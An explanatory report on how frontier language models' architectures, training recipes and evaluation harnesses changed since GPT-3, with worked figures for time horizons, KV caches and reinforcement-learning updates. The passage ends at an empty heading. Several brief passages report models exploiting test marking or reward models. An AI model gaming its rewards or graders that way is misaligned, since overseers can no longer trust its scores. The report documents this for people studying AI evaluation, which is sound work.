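# How fast frontier language models, their training and their harnesses change, and what that means for forecasting capabilities

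## What makes up a frontier AI system, and how is its ability measured?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it. Since about 2020, they have formed the core of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new ones every few months, and a release often changes the network's design, its training and the software around it at the same time. Forecasts of what AI will do in a few years rest largely on these systems' test results, so the limits of those forecasts depend on what the tests measured and exactly which system was tested.

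### The model

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is usually a short word or part of a longer one. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Nearly all of today's models are based on a 2017 design called the transformer, whose layers do two jobs.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. In "the trophy won't fit in the case, it is too big", attention can add information from "trophy" to the vector for "it". A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it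 to the text and repeats the calculation.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers in these calculations that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Most of the adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures prediction error as the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. For a single token, the loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 1/4, about 0.69 if it was 1/2, and 0 if it was 1.

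Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining: training on examples of good answers, on ratings of answers, and on large numbers of problems that a program can check. These stages mostly have goals other than predicting ordinary text, so a model can become much more useful without a change in its pretraining loss.

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule assumes that every token passes through every parameter, which isn't true of many newer models.

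### Four parts that change separately

The architecture is the design of the network, including its layers, how they connect and what each computes. The training recipe is the data, the objectives, the order of the stages and their settings. Together they determine the weights, but a developer can change one without changing the other. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the architecture and pretrained weights of its earlier V3, but changed the post-training.

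A customer can change two other parts of the system, the running settings and the harness, in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. Running settings include the reasoning effort (how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers), the token budget and any limit on the number of steps. The harness is the software that supplies the model with context, runs the tools it calls and controls when it continues or stops.

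A product name therefore doesn't identify one exact system. In the notes to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level for each test, and warns that the production version of ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompts and tools differ. OpenAI also notes that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a test of turning recent browser vulnerabilities into working attacks, under the test's limit of 300 turns. Without retraining, the same model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

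### One coding task, two systems

METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on a collection of software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. The solver must infer from example files how data in one format maps onto another, then write a Python script that converts the data.

In 2022, testers usually gave a model such a task in a single prompt. The tester pasted in the instructions and as much of the examples as would fit, and the model wrote a script in one pass as its final answer. If one example file put the day before the month and the script assumed the reverse, the attempt failed, and nothing in the set-up could have revealed the mistake before the tester marked it.

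A 2026 agent gets the same instructions and the use of a computer. The model writes a short plan and requests the example files, and the harness opens them and returns their contents. The model writes a script, the harness runs it, and the output differs from the examples in two places. The harness adds that result to the model's context. The model's next version of the script handles the dates correctly, the test output matches the examples, and the agent submits its work. This might take thirty calls to the model, where the older system made one.

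Both attempts end in a pass or a fail, and people report both as "the model's score". The older figure is the chance that one unbroken stretch of text is right. The newer one is the chance that the model reaches a right answer by drafting, running and repairing its work before the budget runs out. In a hypothetical case where the first draft is right 40% of the time and each revision after a failed test run fixes the script half the time, the same weights score 40% with a single answer and 85% with up to two revisions.

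The loop also requires abilities that a one-prompt test cannot measure, such as changing course after an action fails. Kwa and colleagues classified a sample of failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks.

### What goes into a score

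A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is normally the share of tasks that a system passes. The score can depend on how repeated runs are counted. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 problems in the top tier of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, one through the ChatGPT web app and one through Epoch's own harness. Each run solved six problems, or 13%, but not the same six. If a problem counts as solved when either run solved it, the score is 17%.

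Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, the harness and the token budget. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try the model on a small development set, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards they look for runs that passed by exploiting the marking and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least a week or two. Without this kind of effort, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the tester may have failed to bring it out.

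At the other end of the scale, a benchmark saturates when the best systems score near the maximum. It then no longer separates them, and a much better successor gets the same score. Benchmarks now saturate quickly, which makes it hard to compare systems released a few years apart, because the test that suited the older system is too easy for the newer one and the newer test is too hard for the older one. To address this, Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR measures tasks by the time people need to complete them.

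### The time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To compute it, METR first pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable timing, an expert's estimate has to serve; Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put that share at 29% of the 228 tasks. Agents then attempt every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

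p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each system. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve. At t = h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths. It passes eight times on the 15-minute tasks, five times on the one-hour tasks and twice on the four-hour tasks. The curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 runs through all three points, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon on the same curve is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. A successor with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the same β should pass about 98% of the 15-minute tasks, 94%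 of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the four-hour tasks. None of these success rates is near 50%, so the successor's horizon has to be estimated by extending the curve beyond the data.

METR has run into this problem. When METR (2026) released the current version of its task suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. A March note by METR (2026) showed that a strictly better record can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Changing the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because the curve no longer had to bend to fit a few failures on easy tasks. By May, METR was marking estimates above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. It has since built harder tasks, on which *AI R&D-relevant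 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent keeps working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means a 50% success rate averaged across two-hour tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed roughly a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the code. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix the same issues.

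The same proportional increase in task length can mean a large or a small increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon describes a whole system, including its running settings, rather than a model alone. GPT-6 Astra manages many hours of work on METR's tasks in one configuration, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes when the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The second figure comes from different tasks, so dividing one horizon by the other would be wrong.

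### How fast the numbers move

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety later recorded 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Center said it had paired the newer models with a stronger harness, so an unknown part of the rise comes from the software around the models.

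The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but that access probably explains little of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro, an intermediate model, scored 38% overall, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those it could not.

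That test went from nearly impossible to nearly useless in fourteen months, and AI systems become unavailable just as quickly. For its January 2026 update, METR measured only 14 of the 33 models it had covered before, partly because some were no longer available and partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness. The first versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were already unavailable for the original 2025 study, so Kwa and colleagues had to use stand-ins that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. Today's leading systems will probably be unavailable by late 2028 too, which raises the question of what anyone can infer from their measurements about the systems of that time.

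## How have model architectures changed since GPT-3?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are dense decoder-only transformers. "Dense" means that the model uses every parameter to process each token. "Decoder-only" means that a single stack of layers processes the prompt and generates the answer, and the computation for each token can use only that token and those before it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which pass along a vector of 12,288 numbers for each token, and it accepts at most 2,048 tokens. Many models released in 2026 accept a million tokens. Supporting such long inputs took changes to almost every component inside the layers, mostly to save memory or computation.

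OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their leading models, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and somewhat behind the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's spring models, estimates the gap at three to six months on reasoning tests. The closed models may use the same techniques, or better ones that outsiders haven't seen.

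### Position

Attention by itself is almost insensitive to word order, because a query matches a key equally well wherever the key's token is in the text. GPT-3 therefore adds a learned vector for each position to the vector of the token there. It has these vectors for only 2,048 positions, so it has none to add for tokens beyond that point.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) replaces the table with a rotation. The layer splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n turns by nθ, their match depends on (m − n)θ, which is set by how far apart the two tokens are. Each pair has its own θ, so fast-turning pairs can separate neighbouring tokens while slow-turning pairs separate distant ones. Developers can extend a trained model to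 longer texts by slowing the rotations. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a context length of 262,144 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 as trained and about a million with this adjustment.

Some newer models use less position encoding. DeepSeek-V4 encodes position by rotating numbers in each query and key, but it rotates only the last 64. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has no position encoding (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Word order still affects K3's output because most of its layers update a running memory one token at a time.

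### The KV cache

Memory is the other obstacle to long texts. To produce each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and the software stores them in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. Each GPT-3 layer produces a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each, and each number takes two bytes:

2 × 96 layers × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB per token

A full 2,048-token prompt therefore needs 9.7 GB of cache, which is manageable. At 100,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a coding agent's transcript, the cache would reach 472 GB, so a single user's cache would fill the memory of six Nvidia H100 chips.

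Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having groups of attention heads share one set of keys and values. Heads are the attention calculations that a layer runs side by side, and in GPT-3 each of the 96 heads in a layer has its own queries, keys and values. With grouped-query attention, only the queries stay separate. If GPT-3 used eight sets of keys and values instead of 96, its cache would be one-twelfth the size. The effect on quality is less clear. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, cites ablations (experiments that change one component and keep the rest) in which grouped-query attention did about as well as separate keys and values, but also one by DeepSeek in which it did worse.

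DeepSeek's own solution was multi-head latent attention. The layer compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector, stores only that, and expands it again when the heads need it. This takes an extra matrix multiplication, and in DeepSeek's ablation it slightly outperformed the original design. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, stores 512 compressed numbers per layer and another 64 that carry the rotary position:

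61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 KB per token

That is 67 times less than GPT-3 needs, and 100,000 tokens now fit in 7 GB.

The saving matters most for agents. The coding agent described earlier called its model about thirty times, and each call included the whole transcript so far. If the server still has the cache from the previous call, it only has to process the new tokens. Caches small enough to keep on disk between calls make this practical, and customers pay less for cached tokens. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's consumer brand, launched K3 at $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for tokens in the cache, and reported that more than 90% of input in coding work came from the cache. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million input tokens.

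### Reading less of the context

Even a compact cache grows with every token, and under full attention the model reads the whole cache at every step. The total computation for attention therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, so the software can discard older keys and values. Google's Gemma 3 has five such layers, each with a 1,024-token window, for every layer with full attention. At 100,000 tokens this cuts the cache to about 18% of its full size, and in Google's ablation it had little effect on quality. GPT-3 already alternated full attention with a locally banded pattern, and a cache tailored to that pattern could be somewhat smaller than the figure above. Mistral used sliding windows in earlier models but dropped them in Mistral Small 3.1. Raschka guesses that the windows save memory without making answers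 faster, and that ordinary attention has better-optimised code.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. In its simplest form, a layer keeps a matrix S, adds the product of each new token's value and key, and reads the matrix by multiplying it by the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

With linear attention, the millionth token takes no more computation to process than the tenth, but new entries in the memory matrix pile up on top of old ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two remedies. The delta rule looks up the value the matrix already returns for a key and adds only the difference between that and the new value, which overwrites the old one. A forget gate makes old content fade, at a separate learned rate for each channel. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention uses both.

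A fixed memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers usually keep some layers with full attention. Moonshot's K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention, according to its model card, and only the full-attention layers have a cache that grows with the text. Moonshot first tried this design in a smaller model. *Kimi Linear*, the report on that model, describes the hybrid as the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts.

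*LLM Architecture Evolution*, by the blogger jianyuh, records that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a linear-attention hybrid in M1 but returned to full attention in M2. In February 2026, M2.5 kept full attention in all 62 layers. In June, M3 switched 57 of its 60 layers to learned sparse attention, and M3's October successor uses sparse attention in all 60.

Learned sparse attention stores keys and values for the whole text but reads only a selection. DeepSeek's version adds a small indexer to the layer. The indexer gives every earlier position s a cheap score for the current token t, and the main attention then runs only on the positions with the highest scores:

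I(t, s) = Σₕ wₜ,ₕ · ReLU(qₜ,ₕ · kₛ)

Here q and k are short queries and keys used only by the indexer, h runs over its heads, w is the weight of each head, and ReLU sets negative matches to zero. Moonshot adopted the method in November 2026 for K3.1 Pro, where it replaces full attention in the 24 layers that still used it in K3. For each token, each of these layers now reads at most 2,048 positions, or 2% of a 100,000-token text. This reduces computation but not storage. The cache still has to keep every position, because one that scores low for this token may score high for the next, and it also has to hold the indexer's keys. By Raschka's figures, the cache grows from 28 KB per token in K3 to 34 KB in K3.1 Pro.

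DeepSeek-V4 also reduces storage, by using learned weights to merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens into each entry and attend only to selected entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers in V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, select the top 512 entries, and 20 use a cache compressed 128 to 1. The most recent tokens remain available uncompressed through a short sliding window. At a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, which already had sparse attention. Its cache is about 2% of the size needed for a common form of grouped-query attention.

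In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) added sharing between layers. Several layers share one set of stored entries, and some also reuse another layer's selection. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so the server can process nearly all of a prompt with the lower 20 alone. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading and 16 billion while writing, which suits agents because they read far more than they write. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

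The table compares caches at two bytes per number. It leaves out the parts that don't grow with the text, such as sliding windows and linear-attention memory. The figures for GPT-3 and DeepSeek V3 are worked out above, and the rest follow from Raschka's gallery.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 4.7 MB | 472 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 70 KB | 7.0 GB |
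| MiniMax M2.5 (February 2026) | 254 KB | 25 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April 2026) | 6.9 KB | 0.69 GB |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 28 KB | 2.8 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 3.2 KB | 0.32 GB |

V4.1-Flash stores most of the numbers in its key-value cache in about four bits each, which reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token, roughly 5,300 times less than GPT-3's.

Developers haven't settled on one attention method. Raschka's gallery has eleven entries dated between 1 and 23 November 2026. Five use learned sparse attention, three mix sliding windows with full attention, two mix full attention with linear or similar fixed-memory layers, and one uses full attention throughout. Developers agree much more about feed-forward networks, where ten of the eleven entries use a mixture of experts.

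### Mixture of experts

About two-thirds of GPT-3's parameters are in its feed-forward networks, and the model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward network with a router and many smaller networks, called experts. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

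Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts, from which a router picks eight per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. V3 therefore does about a fifth of GPT-3's parameter-related computation per token, despite having nearly four times as many parameters. When training compute is estimated at six operations per parameter per token, the correct parameter count is the active one, because using the total would overstate V3's compute by a factor of about 18.

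The hardware still has to hold all 671 billion parameters. If the router keeps sending tokens to the same experts, the others are undertrained and their chips sit idle. To counter this, DeepSeek adjusts each expert's score, raising it when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when it gets too many. The router uses the adjusted scores only to choose which experts run, and the original scores still weight their outputs.

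Designs have since become sparser. K3 routes each token to 16 of 896 experts and to two shared ones, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. That is 3.7%, compared with 5.5% in V3. K3 also halves the length of each token's vector before the routed experts process it, which reduces the computation each of those experts needs.

### Residual connections, lookup tables and loops

The way layers connect hardly changed until 2026. GPT-3 uses residual connections, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum that the next layer takes as input. Every layer's output has the same weight, so each layer's share of the sum shrinks as a model gets deeper.

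Moonshot's attention residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted one. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is

aₗ = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢvᵢ

where v₀ is the token's initial vector, the other vᵢ are the outputs of the earlier layers, and the weights α add up to one. The layer sets the weights by comparing a learned query with each earlier output, much as ordinary attention compares tokens. Keeping every output would take too much memory, so K3 adds up the outputs within blocks of mostly 12 layers and attends to the block totals, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains.

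Raschka describes attention residuals as the only new part of K3 that isn't meant to improve efficiency. They add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model. Another developer's ablation supports the claim that they improve quality. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), attention residuals lowered the loss of models with 5 to 15 billion parameters by about 0.017, which raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.7%. Scores on several knowledge and mathematics benchmarks rose by three to five points.

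DeepSeek-V4 widens the path instead, keeping several running sums in parallel and learning how to mix them. Earlier versions of this idea often became unstable in training when models had many layers. DeepSeek requires every mixing matrix to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to one, so that repeated mixing can't amplify the signal.

Developers have also added lookup tables to some models. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in a memory module called Engram, on top of 552 billion in the main network. The software takes the last two, three and four tokens, converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables and retrieves the vectors stored there. A gate then controls how much these vectors contribute to the model's calculation. After "Alexander the Great", for instance, a lookup could supply a vector for the whole name, which the model's layers would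 otherwise have to build up from its parts. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the server can fetch the vectors from cheaper memory ahead of time. Recent models from Alibaba and Meituan have similar tables.

Looped models run some of their layers more than once per token, which adds computation without adding parameters. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 78 distinct layers but runs the middle 28 twice, so each token goes through 106 layer steps. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle 12 layers three times. It has 3.4 billion distinct active parameters but uses as much computation per token as an unlooped model with 5.4 billion. Even the active parameter count is therefore no longer a reliable measure of computation.

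### Is it still the same architecture?

Raschka asks whether these changes are groundbreaking or are "polishing the same architectural foundations", and there's a good case for polishing. DeepSeek-V4 is still a transformer that alternates attention and feed-forward layers, as GPT-2 did. Most of K3's new parts are more efficient versions of old ones. Developers also still use plain designs for demanding work. In October 2026, one released a dense 33-billion-parameter model for coding agents with ordinary grouped-query attention in all 52 layers and a context window of 524,288 tokens. Moonshot built K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code on the same text architecture, so any gains between them must have come from elsewhere, chiefly training.

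The argument that architectures have really changed is that the savings made new uses possible. DeepSeek-V4 argues that the quadratic cost of ordinary attention holds back long agent tasks and reasoning models, which improve by writing longer chains of reasoning. Few customers could afford an agent that needs a 472 GB cache. Sparse experts similarly make larger models practical, since V3 can store what it learns in 671 billion parameters while computing with only 37 billion at a time.

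Which view is more useful depends on the test. On short questions, the measured gains from new components range from almost nothing for sliding windows to a few points for attention residuals, so a forecaster could nearly ignore architecture. On long agent tasks, architecture affects the score even if each step is no better, because it helps determine how many steps a system can take within a fixed budget. Nobody can say with much confidence how much progress is due to architecture, because developers change the data and training at the same time and often document them poorly. Moonshot estimates in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure covers architecture, training and data together.

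## How have training recipes changed since GPT-3?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a single stage, to predict the next token. A frontier model in 2026 starts the same way but then goes through several more stages, most of which reward it for doing a task well.

### Pretraining alone

GPT-3 learned to continue documents, mostly from web text. Given a question, it might answer or add more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Users worked around this with few-shot prompts, which put several solved examples before the real question to make an answer the most likely continuation. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more hard problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

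Pretraining has grown and improved since GPT-3. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, about 110 times as many as GPT-3. DeepSeek starts with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthens them in steps to a million. It removes mass-produced machine-written pages from its web data and adds material from agent tasks in a late phase called mid-training. Before any post-training, V4-Flash beats the older V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests while using about a third as many parameters per token. DeepSeek attributes this improvement to the combination of architecture, data and training methods.

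### Instructions and preferences

Instruction tuning turns a model that continues documents into one that answers requests. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the set of texts is much smaller and more carefully chosen than in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of the model's own answers. OpenAI combined it with instruction tuning in InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts their choice:

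P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B on the reward model, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. With a two-point lead, it is 88%. The developer then has the language model write many answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

RLHF made models far easier to use, but people can prefer wrong answers. The reward model also only approximates what people prefer, and long training against it tends to produce answers that score well because of its errors. This limits how much computation a developer can usefully spend on RLHF.

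### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs submitted code against a set of tests. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way, but OpenAI published little about the method. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and described the training in detail. The fullest account is a *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which sets out an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization.

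For a single question, one update works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each final answer. Suppose four are right and twelve are wrong. The right ones get a reward of 1 and the wrong ones get 0.
3. The algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group. This is the answer's advantage:

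   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in right answers more probable and the tokens in wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

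If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is +3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model already solves some of the time.

The full objective also limits how far the weights can move. The algorithm maximises the average over the group of

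min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D_KL

where ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. DeepSeek generates 8,192 answers at a time and uses them for 16 successive updates, so the weights have already changed by the time the algorithm reaches the last batch. The clip function removes the incentive to push an answer's probability beyond a set ratio. D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

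An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a separate network to estimate how well the model is likely to do on each question. The newer method uses the group's average instead, so training is simpler and takes less compute.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first applied the rule to the pretrained V3 weights, with no instruction tuning, and named the result R1-Zero. It prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. It rewarded correct answers and use of this format, and did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers.

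During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. No one had shown it examples of this, but an answer that starts badly and recovers earns the full reward, so training makes recovery more common. Both the score and the answer length jumped after update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

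R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built R1 by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores at each stage, in percent. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
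|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checked answers only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on a large mixed set | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Checked answers plus preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first fine-tuning stage made the model much better at following instructions but left it 19 points behind R1-Zero in mathematics. The last stage barely changed the mathematics score but added 25 points on AlpacaEval. A forecaster who followed only one of these tests would have judged the importance of the last stage very differently depending on which test it was.

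Part of the gain on preference tests may also depend on the kind of judge. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. V3 had compared the answers in each pair using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, another preference test. R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in the same stage. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, because training with them for longer led the model to exploit the reward model.

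### Tools, synthetic data and distillation

R1 could not use tools. Most training since then has aimed at models that can, and the group-relative update works for them with little change. The model now attempts a whole task, with perhaps dozens of tool calls, and the program checks the end state, for example by running a repository's tests. Every action in a successful run becomes more probable, including useless ones, so long tasks need many runs to separate good decisions from lucky ones. *MLExpert* (2026) lists several such projects, including Search-R1, which trains a model to search over several turns, and SWE-Gym, which trains coding agents on records of work in executable environments. It also lists Ornith-1.5, which trains a model to invent tasks, build its own harness and solve the tasks.

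Each run needs its own isolated computing environment, and DeepSeek built a platform that manages hundreds of thousands of them at once. The platform logs every command so that an interrupted run can resume. If the software instead restarted unfinished answers from scratch, short answers would be more likely to be completed, and the model would learn to write shorter ones.

Some developers now train a model with the harness it will use. Meta says it trained its model together with its coding agent, Muse Code (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). The training data included successful runs from that harness, and training also covered how the harness summarises long contexts and delegates parts of a task to other agents.

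Successful runs like these are synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. A common way to make it is rejection sampling, in which the model answers each prompt many times, a checker discards the failures, and the developer fine-tunes a model on what remains. DeepSeek used rejection sampling for R1's large mixed training set. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that the set had about 800,000 examples.

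Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 to improve several much smaller models. In V4 it also used distillation to combine skills. It trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled more than ten of them into a single model by minimising

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

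Here π_θ stands for the student's token probabilities, π_Eᵢ for those of specialist i, and wᵢ for that specialist's weight. The student writes an answer, and at every token the loss compares the student's probabilities with the specialist's across the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A 10,000-token answer therefore provides 10,000 detailed corrections, whereas the group-relative update would use a single reward. Because the student trains on its own text, the corrections apply to mistakes it actually makes. In V4, this step entirely replaced an earlier stage that used reinforcement learning to train one model on all kinds of tasks.

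### How far does more reinforcement learning go?

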